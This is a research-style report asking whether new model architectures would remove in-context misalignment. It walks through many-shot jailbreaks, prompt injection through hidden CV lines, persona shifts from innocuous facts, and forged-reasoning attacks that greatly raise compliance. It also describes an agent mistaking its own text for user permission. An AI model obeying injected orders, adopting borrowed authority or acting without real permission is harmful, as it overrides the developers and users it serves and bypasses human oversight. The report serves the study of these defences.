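# Would different model architectures remove in-context misalignment?

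## What is in-context misalignment, and what counts as changing the architecture?

In-context misalignment is behaviour by a language model that violates the norms its developer trained it to follow and that is caused only by the text the model is given, without retraining or changes to its code. That text may contain examples of bad conduct or an order from a source with no authority to give one, or it may just be a very long conversation. Researchers have produced the effect in models from most of the large developers. Nearly all of those models share one basic design, the transformer, and it is not obvious how much of the effect is due to that design.

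### Tokens, context and training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. At the start of 2023 that was about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024); by April 2024 some models accepted a million or more. The model can draw only on the text in its window and on its weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training sets. The window includes the developer's instructions, the user's question, any web page the model has fetched and the model's own earlier replies.

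The transformer handles that text with a mechanism called attention, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as helping a model focus on the most relevant parts of its input. In the usual left-to-right model, each layer computes, for every token, how relevant each earlier token is, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. The basic mechanism doesn't make a sentence from a stranger's web page any less available than a rule the developer wrote.

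Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and its weights shift a little to reduce each error. The result is a base model, which continues text well but is a poor assistant. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, notes that OpenAI's original GPT-3, from 2020, often answered a simple factual question by repeating it or producing variations on it. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows requests but declines some. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, often based on human judgements. The model learns norms such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness mostly at this stage. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed.

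Developers usually adjust a finished model by writing a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's input. This works because of in-context learning, the model's adjustment to a task or pattern from the text it receives. For example, a model given two English sentences with their French translations, then a third English sentence alone, will supply the missing French. In Millière's notation, the context holds K worked pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K), followed by a new input x. The model has to infer from the pairs how x maps to y and apply that to the new input. More pairs generally give better results. In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect lasts only while the text stays in the context window.

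### Override by example and override by instruction

Millière defines alignment by a system's outputs and deliberately takes no position on whether a model could have values of its own. In-context misalignment is also defined by behaviour, but it presupposes that training gave the model some norm to depart from. A base model that continues an abusive text abusively is doing what its training rewarded, so the context has not overridden any norm.

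Some developers publish the norms they train their models towards. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in conversation. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, followed by those of the developer building a product on the model, then the user's, then defaults that context can override. Every message also has a role, which labels its source. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants it.

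The ranking matters because developers usually want models to respond to context. If a user asks for a realistic pirate, the model will use some swearing that its defaults normally discourage, and OpenAI considers that correct. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* treats a request for a comic roasting the same way, but it does not let users override the rule against helping with a bomb. Misalignment occurs when part of the context makes the model depart from a norm that this part had no authority to change.

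In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a developer tells a model acting as a maths tutor to give a ninth-grade student hints and never the full solution. The student then orders it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. The right reply is another hint. Giving the solution instead would be override by instruction, meaning in-context misalignment caused by an order in text that lacks the authority to give it.

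Now suppose the student gives no order. He pastes in thirty finished tutoring sessions in which the tutor always writes out the whole answer, then types a new problem. If the model also writes out the whole answer, that is override by example. The model picks up a pattern from the context, as in the French exercise. Override by example usually involves demonstrations, but it can also involve a set of suggestive facts or a long stretch of dialogue, as long as nothing in the context orders the change.

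Neither form requires bad intent. In a test case on OpenAI's alignment blog, a developer limits a bot to exactly one haiku per reply, and a user wants three to choose from for a romantic gift. A model that writes three lets a well-meaning user overrule the developer.

A recent experiment shows override by example in fairly pure form, and also shows how the two forms can overlap. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview sets of eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports. The advice appeared in the model's context either as an assistant's answers to users or as documents to consult. On 35 questions unrelated to finance, physical risk or similar topics, 28.6% of the model's answers were misaligned when the financial advice had appeared as an assistant's answers, compared with 1.1% when it had appeared as documents.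 Several other frontier and open-weight models showed no such gap.

But when Liu and colleagues added an explicit request to continue in the style of the documents, the rate on their full question set rose from 0% to 68%. Such a context contains both bad examples and a request to follow them. Both labels can apply to it because they describe what is in the text.

### Where the familiar attacks fit

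A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. It can work by instruction, such as announcing a fictional mode in which the rules no longer apply, or by example. The many-shot attack, the clearest jailbreak by example, fills a long context with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024), which described the attack, reports that it keeps getting more effective as dialogues are added, up to hundreds of them. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta among those affected, and concludes that no particular prompt format or training recipe is responsible.

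Prompt injection is override by instruction in which the instruction comes from a third party's text. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. If the model follows it, the model has treated data as an instruction. The recruiter did nothing wrong, and the candidate never had access to the system.

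Researchers use these terms differently, which makes the literature harder to compare. Millière counts jailbreaks as prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) calls an injection "direct" when a user's input overrides the system's instructions and "indirect" when the instruction is in a web page or email. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) reserves "prompt injection" for instructions that arrive through external data. From here on, this report uses the term in that narrower sense, to mean an instruction planted in material that the model is meant only to process.

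The remaining type is drift over long conversations, where no single message causes the misalignment. It counts as override by example because the accumulated dialogue, including the model's own replies, sets the pattern for what comes next. In the best-known case, from early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on a version of GPT-4, talked with a *New York Times* journalist for two hours and eventually wrote that it wanted to be human, had a desire for destruction and was in love with him. Because this was a single conversation with nothing to compare it to, we can't separate the effect of its length from the effect of what the journalist asked.

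### The question Millière left open

Millière uses the phrase "in-context misalignment" in a 2023 paper, where he argues that the weakness is closely tied to in-context learning and so will be hard to remove without making the models less useful. Near the end, he considers two ways the technology might develop.

In one future Millière considers, the transformer stays dominant. He saw a notable risk that the alignment problem would then go unsolved for as long as the known kinds of attack kept working, and he expected longer context windows to make this worse by leaving more room for hostile text. The largest window he mentions is 100,000 tokens. In the other future, a theoretical breakthrough leads to more capable systems with radically different architectures. He wrote that these systems might resist current attacks completely, but he saw no guarantee of it because robust alignment had proved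 so hard with the systems that existed then.

He gave the second possibility a single paragraph and named no candidate design. Candidates now exist, so experiments can address at least part of the question.

### Four meanings of "architectural"

Strictly speaking, a model's architecture is the fixed structure of its computation, as distinct from its training data, training objective and surrounding software. In practice, people use the word for at least four kinds of change, and evidence about one may barely apply to the others.

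The most literal kind of architecture change replaces the layers that mix information between tokens. A state space model, such as Mamba, reads text in order and keeps a fixed-size running memory, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token. A hybrid model combines attention layers with state space or other recurrent layers. Diffusion language models fit less neatly because they can use attention layers much like a transformer's. They differ in their training objective and in the order they write, filling in masked text over several passes instead of writing left to right.

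A designer can also change how the input is represented without changing the layers. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the application, not the model, sets the role of each message. But the message is turned into a sequence of tokens before it reaches the model, and a developer can send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. David C makes the general point that inside a language model there is no distinction between data and instructions, only a next token to predict. A different design might attach the role to every token as a separate signal that nobody can forge by typing. This would change the computation, even in an otherwise ordinary transformer.

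The training regime (what a model trains on, in what order and towards what objective) is not architecture in the strict sense. The two are easy to confuse when a new model has both new layers and new training and behaves better than its predecessor. A base model and the assistant a developer makes from it can have the same layers, yet the assistant will refuse requests that the base model would simply continue as text. Any comparison between architectures has to hold training constant, because otherwise the differences it finds may come from training.

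In its broadest sense, "architecture" includes the software around the model. Millière discusses "language agent architectures", which give a language model extra components for memory, planning and action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models such as GPT-5 from systems such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. A system may include filters on inputs and outputs, or limits on the actions the model can trigger. David C endorses one simple rule of this kind, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An email from a stranger could then still override the model's instructions, but it could not make the model do anything the stranger had no right to do. The rule makes the system safer but leaves the model as easy to override as before.

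### Fix and patch

Any of these changes might reduce the number of failures without removing their cause. In this report, an architectural fix is a change to the computation that removes a class of failures, including cases nobody trained against. A patch makes known failures rarer or harder to produce but leaves their cause in place.

Database security has an example of a fix. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this without anyone having to foresee the attacker's wording. They send the command and the data separately, so that, as David C explains, the database engine can never interpret the data as an instruction, whatever it contains.

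Microsoft responded to the Bing Chat episode with what Millière calls a patch. It added lines to the system prompt telling the chatbot not to discuss its own existence or be accusatory, and the chatbot then behaved much more acceptably. But those lines were only more text in the context. Anthropic trained a model to refuse requests that looked like many-shot attacks, but this only increased the number of dialogues needed to produce harmful answers. Shortening the context window would prevent many-shot attacks entirely, as Anthropic points out, but users would lose the long inputs they want. A handful of demonstrations would also still fit, and that was enough in work Millière cites.

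Patches can be very useful. Another of Anthropic's measures, which classifies and modifies the prompt before the model receives it, cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the behaviour sought) from 61% to 2% in one case. Researchers can't tell from that drop alone whether the cause is gone. To find out, they need to test the model against attackers who know the defence, and compare it with a model that lacks only the change under test.

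## How does text in the context override what a model was trained to do?

A new architecture can remove in-context misalignment only if it acts on the cause, and override by example and override by instruction appear to have different causes. Researchers have good measurements of how override by example grows and two rival explanations of what produces it. For override by instruction, they have found a signal inside several models that predicts fairly well which attacks will succeed.

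### How examples accumulate

The best measurements of override by example come from the many-shot attack. Anthropic did more than count how often a model complied. For each harmful request, its researchers took a particular harmful reply and computed the probability that the model gave to it after n example dialogues. This picks up changes that a count would miss. If the probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a few hundred attempts will probably show no successes either time. Averaged over many requests, the measurements fit a power law:

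−log P(harmful reply | n examples) = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is the negative log-probability of the reply, which is zero when the model is certain to give that reply and grows as the reply becomes less likely. C sets how high the curve starts, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the level it approaches as n grows. If K is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line, so researchers call C the intercept and α the slope or exponent.

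With the invented values C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the reply has a probability of about 2% after one example, 14% after four, 37% after sixteen and 61% after sixty-four. Every fourfold increase in examples halves the negative log-probability. The formula has no threshold at which the context suddenly overrides the training.

Anthropic's researchers tried the attack on requests for help with harmful activities, on yes/no personality questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, and on harmless questions that a model under attack answers with insults. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. For the harmful requests, they tested prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the attack's effectiveness did not plateau. They also compared Claude 2.0 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on the personality questions, and about 128 examples were enough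 for the attack to work on every model. These models are now old. They are also all transformers, so these results alone can't show how much of the effect is due to that architecture.

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability of harm, because their exponents were larger. Larger models are usually better at learning from their context, and they learned this pattern faster too.

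Supervised training on examples of good answers raised the curve's intercept, and so did the reinforcement learning that followed. A trained model was therefore less likely to give the harmful reply when it had seen no examples. Neither stage reduced the exponent, so the trained model starts out safer, but its resistance falls at the same rate as examples are added. In the invented case above, doubling C would multiply the number of examples an attacker needs by four. That helps if the context window is short, but combining the many-shot attack with certain other jailbreaks lowers the intercept again, which undoes some of the gain. Training on many-shot attacks also left the exponent about the same, which is one reason to check the exponent when judging a proposed fix.

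Anthropic's researchers think text in the context probably overrides training through ordinary in-context learning from bad examples. They found power laws of the same kind on harmless tasks, including trivia and logic questions, and they call this "some evidence" of a shared mechanism. It isn't strong evidence, because quite different processes can produce power laws. The researchers also studied a simplified mathematical model of induction heads, attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it. Two versions of the mechanism produced power laws, but the researchers left it to later work to check whether either operates in a real model.

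In another experiment, the final request was about deception. Examples that all concerned discrimination didn't work, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception itself. The mixture contained no relevant answer to copy, so the model seems to have inferred something general about the assistant in the dialogues, and it needed varied examples to do so.

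The other experiment showed that a many-shot attack doesn't need the official user and assistant labels. The researchers swapped the labels on the dialogues, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes moved the intercept but hardly changed the slope, and if anything they made the attack more effective. As the examples went on, the model's internal representations of the substitute labels came to resemble those of real user and assistant labels.

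### Harmless facts that shift a persona

Earlier work found that fine-tuning a model on a few harmless facts about a historical figure can make it adopt that figure's persona on unrelated subjects. Berczi, Kim and colleagues asked whether the same facts, which unlike the examples in a many-shot attack are not plainly bad, would do this if they were only placed in the context. They posted their work on the forum LessWrong in 2026, and it has not been peer reviewed.

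The facts were true, innocuous details about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace, favourite music and daily habits. Each was written as a question with a first-person answer. The experimenters put k of these pairs in the context and then asked one more question. Five of the test questions were about identity, such as the model's name and year of birth. Another five tested alignment on unrelated matters, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The experimenters asked each question 20 times in separate conversations for every value of k, and another model graded the answers.

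In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the share of answers that identified the speaker as Hitler rose along an S-shaped curve and passed the halfway point at about six facts. Alignment fell as that share rose, but the size of the fall is uncertain. In the post's summary, the average alignment score falls from about 92 out of 100 to about 53, while in its detailed results Llama scores 20 to 30 with 32 facts. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell only from about 91 to 74. Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B showed the same pattern more weakly, and GPT-OSS was the most resistant. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the share of Hitler answers levelled off at around 90%, but alignment fell only to between 70 and 80.

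A model can also learn from the context alone which persona goes with which format. Berczi and colleagues put facts about Hitler inside arbitrary tags and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers typical of an AI assistant. When the final question carried the tags, the model answered as Hitler almost every time. Without them, it stayed closer to a normal assistant. The result reversed when they tagged the assistant's answers instead.

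Up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, drawn from other datasets in the fine-tuning work, produced essentially no shift in persona. The post's explanation is that an override needs a coherent character that is already common in the pretraining data. This is plausible and loosely fits the results for other characters. Lines from the Terminator films moved GPT-4.1 to an evil persona about 44% of the time after a single example, although the same model was fairly resistant to the Hitler facts. But nobody has measured how familiar each character is to each model and used that to predict the curve.

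### Updating a belief about who is talking

Berczi and colleagues explain the S-shaped curve with a model they take from earlier work by Bigelow and others. It treats the language model as if it held a belief about what kind of speaker is producing the text, and revised the belief as evidence comes in. The convenient unit is the log-odds. If the probability of a persona is p, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. The log-odds of a persona are then a sum:

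log-odds = starting value + shift from fine-tuning + shift from context

Suppose the log-odds of the Hitler persona start at −6 and each fact adds 1. With no facts, the probability is about 0.25%. Three facts bring it to 5%, six to 50% and nine to 95%. The model's behavior therefore seems to switch suddenly, even though each fact adds the same amount of evidence.

It also helps explain why harmless facts would lower alignment. The model could treat six answers as separate pieces of information or as the words of one man. The second reading accounts for all six together, so they support it more strongly, and once the model favors it, it affects answers about everything else. Many-shot attacks may work similarly, since an assistant that has complied with a varied list of harmful requests is probably one that complies generally.

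The sum implies that training and context should trade off against each other, and Berczi and colleagues tested this in reverse. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts until it had the persona by default, then filled the context with ordinary assistant answers. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, and 14% after five. Enough training can therefore make a disposition quite hard to shift from the context, at least with the amount of context they used. I would not treat this as a way to make models safe, though, because the same training could make a bad disposition just as hard to shift.

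In its simplest form, the belief account doesn't produce Anthropic's power law. If every example added the same amount to the log-odds, the negative log-probability of the harmful reply would eventually fall exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. The account fits the power law only if later examples add less than earlier ones. The number of examples also isn't all that matters. When Anthropic put demonstrations of refusals before a 205-example attack, the success rate fell by only seven points, to 54%, whereas written warnings before and after the prompt almost stopped the attack. The account can treat a warning as strong evidence about what kind of text this is, but it didn't predict that in advance.

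### In-context learning as hidden training

Millière offers a different explanation, based on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training to reduce its error. In-context learning doesn't change the weights, but some theorists argue that the model's layers carry out an equivalent calculation on the examples in the context, as if they were training a small temporary model inside the large one. Millière calls this "virtual fine-tuning". On this view, a context full of bad examples makes the model unlearn its alignment for as long as the context lasts.

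The idea that examples in the context act like training examples is attractive because fine-tuning undoes alignment so easily. Millière cites work in which fine-tuning on about 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs made a model violate its rules on more than 99% of new test questions. If the idea is right, harmful examples in the context should have a similar effect.

The mathematics behind the idea is easiest to see in a construction by von Oswald and colleagues. Take a simple linear model that predicts y as Wx, and N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). After one step of gradient descent with step size η, its prediction for a new input x becomes

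Wx + (η/N) · Σ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)(xᵢ·x)

The term xᵢ·x measures how similar an earlier input is to the new one, and yᵢ − Wxᵢ is the error on that earlier example. So the correction is a sum of the earlier errors, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. An attention layer also computes similarities and combines information from earlier inputs in proportion to them. With suitable weights, a simplified attention layer can reproduce the gradient descent step exactly.

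That establishes what a transformer could do, but Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that it is little evidence of what trained language models actually do. The experiments behind the theory mostly trained small transformers only on sequences of input-output pairs from one family of problems, such as linear regression, and then tested them on the same family. Language models, by contrast, learn from ordinary text, and their ability to learn from context emerges without being trained for directly.

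The hand-built weights are also unlike real ones. For a model with the dimensions of LLaMA-7B, the construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in two of its main matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. The construction also builds in the number of examples, which a real model would have to work out from the prompt. Shen and colleagues compared successive snapshots of GPT-J during training and found that its weights kept changing while its in-context learning stayed about the same, so the ability can't depend on one setting of the weights.

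Shen and colleagues' most direct objection is that in-context learning is sensitive to the order of the examples, while standard gradient descent isn't, because it averages the error over all the examples before it makes a change. The two therefore can't be the same algorithm. This argument doesn't rule out versions of gradient descent that take examples one at a time, since those do depend on order. But Shen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning and in-context examples changed LLaMA-7B's outputs in different ways, and they concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis". *From Words to Numbers* (2024) also describes the question as still under debate.

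Millière himself warned that most of the support for "virtual fine-tuning" came from toy models whose assumptions might not carry over. The later persona experiments give the idea some indirect support, since facts in the context and facts in the training data led to the same persona. But they also count against a strict equivalence between context and fine-tuning, because the datasets about cities, dishes and birds, which came from fine-tuning research, had no effect in context. It seems safest to treat "virtual fine-tuning" as an analogy for the outcome. It doesn't yet identify a mechanism that a designer could remove.

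### Orders, and who seems to be giving them

A job applicant can hide a line in his CV telling the recruiter's model to approve him. Nothing above explains why the model would follow it, since one sentence is hardly a pattern. To follow the line, the model has to treat it as an instruction from someone entitled to give one.

Software marks the role of each message with role tags, special markers that an ordinary user of a commercial service can't type. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated whether models rely on these tags. They distinguish two ways a model could resist an order in a web page. It could identify the text as tool output, which has no authority whatever it contains, or it could recognise the wording as similar to attacks in its training data. The two can't be told apart when the attack is familiar, but only the first would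 protect against a new one.

To tell them apart, the researchers built "role probes", small classifiers that identify a role from a network's internal activations. They took ordinary web text that wasn't from conversations, made five copies of each passage, and put each copy inside the tags of a different role: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning, or its public answer. They then trained the probe to identify the role from the activations at each token. Because the words were the same in all five copies, the probe could learn only the internal effect of the tags. If they had used real conversations, it might have learned instead that questions tend to come from users.

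They first tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags in place, the tokens of the model's private reasoning scored 85% on average for being reasoning. With every tag removed, they scored 83%. When the whole conversation was put inside user tags, they scored 85% again, and only 2% for being user text. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, but the style of the writing produced that effect without the tags, and even when the tags contradicted it.

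The same pattern held across 200 real conversations and four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. When the researchers relabelled user-written text as tool output, the probe still gave it a score of 76% to 88% for being user text, and never more than 20% for being tool output. The models do register tags, or the probe could not have worked, but when style and tag conflict, style has much more influence.

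### Borrowed authority

If that is right, a model should trust text in the style of a trusted role as much as it trusts that role. Ye and colleagues tested this with text that imitates a model's private reasoning and concludes that a forbidden request is allowed. They put this forged reasoning in a user's message, where it should have no more authority than anything else a user writes. On 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and o4-mini, complied 0 to 4% of the time with the plain requests or with standard jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning, they complied about 60% of the time on average, with rates of 17–52% for the three GPT-5 models and over 80% for the others. In a separate test with agents reading web pages, injected orders succeeded 56 to 70% of the time with forged reasoning. Standard injections mostly succeeded 0 to 2% of the time, although the rate was 26%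 for one model.

The quality of the forged reasoning made little difference. Transparently absurd justifications, such as one based on what the user was wearing, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. This is less surprising if the models treated the text as a conclusion they had already reached than if they evaluated it as a stranger's argument.

The researchers then had another model rewrite the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style of the target's reasoning. The forgeries' success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and their average probe score for being reasoning fell from 79% to 29%. The models' genuine reasoning scored 68%, lower than the original forgeries. This is the best evidence that style is a cause of the failure, but it isn't conclusive, because rewriting can change other things about a text, such as how confident it sounds.

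The model's confusion about roles, measured before it wrote anything, also predicted which attempts would succeed. Among 626 attempts with original or rewritten forgeries, those with the lowest probe scores succeeded 9% of the time and those with the highest succeeded 90%. For conventional prompt injection, the researchers kept the command in the web page fixed and varied only the text around it, some of which claimed that the command came from the user. Such claims had some of the effect of a real tag. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the probe's score for user text increased.

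The probes need access to a model's activations, so the researchers could use them only on open-weight models of moderate size, and the GPT-5 results are based on behaviour alone. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models have learned to treat text that resembles their own reasoning as suspect, without getting better at telling where it came from. If so, the defence doesn't fix the underlying problem, and it could make models less ready to act on reasoning that really is theirs. However, the researchers can't inspect these models' activations to check that interpretation.

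Role confusion can occur without an attacker. The same write-up describes cases where Anthropic's Claude wrote something that sounded like a user's command and later acted on it as though the user had sent it. An agent that needs a person's permission before doing anything consequential could, in this way, mistake its own text for that permission.

### Why training on roles teaches the wrong lesson

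Developers train models to respect roles, but the models often don't learn what the role tags mean. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason. In most such training and testing, the hostile instructions appear only in the user's part of the prompt, so a model can do well by refusing anything that looks hostile, wherever it appears.

In a small test, GPT-3.5 received a system prompt containing a job and some constraints, and an added sentence told it to ignore the constraints. The model should refuse if that sentence comes from the user but comply if it is in the system prompt, which has the authority to change the rules. The original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it was in the system prompt, so it was somewhat sensitive to the source. After fine-tuning on data designed to teach a ranking of roles,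 it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. It was very secure by the usual measure, but it had almost stopped distinguishing between the two sources.

Wang and colleagues then ran a cleaner experiment. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the system prompt set a task and the user's text could be read either as material for the task or as a separate request. For example, if the task was to classify a question, the model had to classify the user's question instead of answering it. The tests used attacks on a password checker. Because the training data contained no attacks, a model couldn't pass by memorizing what attacks look like.

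The fine-tuned models did much better than before, but partly by relying on shortcuts, one of which was the type of task. The models had learned that certain tasks, such as checking grammar, usually came from the system, so they followed such requests even when they came from the user. Swapping the system's text and the user's text hardly changed the output. Adding swapped examples to the training data weakened this shortcut and improved the results considerably.

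The researchers then found that the models used a second shortcut, giving special weight to whatever stood nearest the start of the prompt. Putting a few bland general sentences before the real instruction cut performance on one test from 100% to below 50%. The meaning of those sentences might have caused the drop, so the researchers repeated the test with empty filler, and then by changing only the position numbers that tell the model where each token sits. In both cases, the failure grew with the instruction's distance from the start. Ye and colleagues found something similar in their probes, where later text registered less as system text and extra system tags made no difference.

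Wang and colleagues suspect that the tags are too weak a signal. A pretrained model has seen relatively little text with tags, while the start of a text and the type of task are easy to detect. To strengthen the signal, they left a gap in the position numbers between the system's tokens and the user's, so that every token carried some trace of its source. The table shows the share of attacks that Llama-3-8B resisted.

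| Test | No fine-tuning | Harmless examples | With swapped examples added | With a position gap, no swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

The position gap helped on three of the four tests and slightly hurt results on the other. Better training data helped more on two of the tests. But the researchers found the swapped examples only because they already knew which shortcut to look for, and fixing that one led to another. The position gap doesn't target a particular shortcut, and it also made the models less sensitive to text placed before the instruction. The models were small and the setting was narrow, so the results are stronger evidence for the diagnosis than for the fix.

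### Which changes would help?

If override by example is roughly belief updating, replacing the attention layers shouldn't prevent it, because any model that predicts text well has to use earlier text as evidence about what comes next. A theorem by Wolf and colleagues about long prompts starts from a similar assumption. Different layers might change how quickly the evidence accumulates, or how much of a long context still counts. Training can shift the starting point for this updating, perhaps by a lot. To do more than that, a design would have to stop some kinds of evidence from influencing some kinds of behaviour, while still letting the model learn a translation task from three examples.

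If the gradient descent account were right, changing the layers would be more likely to help, because the known construction depends on the arithmetic of attention, and a layer with different arithmetic might not reproduce it. But there is so little evidence that real models work this way that the account is not a good reason to expect much from such a change.

If role confusion happens because models infer roles more from style than from tags, there is a good reason to give every token its own role signal. The model would also have to learn to rely on that signal over style, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest it won't do so automatically.

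Such marking could help against override by instruction, but it has no obvious effect on override by example. It might help a little when the examples are forged dialogues and the model gives more weight to what appears to be its own past conduct. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did this in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, though several other models didn't. But many-shot attacks still worked when Anthropic's researchers swapped the labels, and users are often entitled to teach a model by example. Even perfect labels would not help in a long conversation that drifts, because the earlier replies really are the model's own.

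## Would any model that learns from its context have this weakness?

If override by example comes from ordinary in-context learning, replacing the transformer may not help much, because other networks learn from context too. Hochreiter and colleagues showed in 2001 that recurrent networks, an older design, could do so. A philosophical argument and a theorem both suggest that a new architecture would have the same weakness if it learned in context. A rival argument is that the weakness comes from the way transformers process tokens.

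### Usefulness against robustness

Millière's argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A language model is useful largely because it can do tasks nobody trained it for, working from the instructions and examples in its context.
2. The same ability lets it pick up harmful patterns, and so undo in context what its training taught it about norms.
3. Developers have no reliable way to restrict this ability on harmful inputs without also restricting it on useful ones.

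Therefore, making a model robust against in-context misalignment will cost it some of its usefulness.

Millière supports the second premise by arguing that in-context learning is a kind of virtual fine-tuning, an idea with little support in real language models. The premise doesn't need it, because the many-shot experiments show directly that models pick up harmful patterns, whatever the mechanism. Millière also cites work by Kotha and colleagues suggesting that fine-tuning mostly changes which task a model infers from its context. The abilities the model learned in pretraining remain, and suitable examples can recover them.

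The third premise is weaker. Training or design can sometimes separate two behaviours that depend on the same mechanism. Millière's main evidence that nobody can separate these two is that every defence known in 2023 failed against some attack, which is weak evidence about what other defences could do. He accepted that the link between usefulness and vulnerability might disappear in models above a certain size, though he saw no compelling evidence for it. He also didn't estimate how much usefulness a model would have to lose to resist attacks. A model that wrongly refused one borderline request in a thousand would be less useful, but few users would mind.

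Another of Millière's reasons for pessimism is that the norms conflict. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and an attacker can use one norm against another. In one well-known jailbreak, a user asked the model to comfort him by playing his late grandmother, who used to tell him bedtime stories about making a weapon. A model that plays along is being helpful in a way its training rewarded. Training doesn't reliably teach models to rank harmlessness above helpfulness when the two conflict, partly because dangerous requests are rare in the training data compared with ordinary ones. Millière discussed these conflicts again in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025).

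Conflicts between norms matter here because exploiting them requires no examples and very little learning by the model. A single request is enough if it makes the forbidden act look kind. A new architecture trained towards the same three norms would presumably have the same conflicts, even if those norms were much harder to override with examples.

### A theorem that doesn't mention attention

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion without any account of how a model learns. They treat a language model as a probability distribution over text, and they write it as a mixture of two components:

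P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved source of text, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad source before the model has read anything. This setup treats the model as a blend of the many sources in its pretraining data, some of them abusive. Safety training makes α small. When the model reads a prompt, the blend shifts towards whichever source was more likely to have produced it.

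The theorem has three assumptions:

- The weight α is greater than zero.
- The bad component stays bad whatever text comes before it. On a scale from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, its average score never rises above some negative number γ.
- The context can keep telling the components apart. When the bad component writes the text, each new sentence adds, on average, more than β to the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability under P₋ and its probability under P₊.

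Given these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof starts with a text of n sentences drawn from the bad component. The log-ratio for such a text is more than βn on average, so at least one text must have a log-ratio above βn. The bad component is at least e^(βn) times as likely as the good one to produce this text, which serves as the prompt. The good component starts with a fixed advantage of (1 − α)/α, while e^(βn) grows exponentially with n. With enough sentences in the prompt, the model's next sentence therefore comes almost entirely from the bad component.

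The proof does not refer to attention or layers. Recurrent networks and state space models also assign probabilities to text, so the theorem applies to them too if they meet its assumptions.

### How many examples does it take?

The calculation is the same sum of log-odds that Berczi and colleagues used for personas. Suppose the bad component has a prior probability of 0.001, and each bad example adds 0.5 nats of evidence, meaning that the bad component was about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as likely as the good one to produce it. The log-odds start at about −6.9 and reach zero (even odds) after about 14 examples. After 20 examples, the bad component has a probability of about 96%.

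Now suppose that better training reduces the prior to one in a million. The log-odds start at −13.8, and even odds take about 28 examples. Each time the bad component becomes a thousand times rarer, reaching even odds takes only about 14 more examples. A prompt of moderate length can therefore still cause misbehavior in a model that almost never misbehaves in ordinary use.

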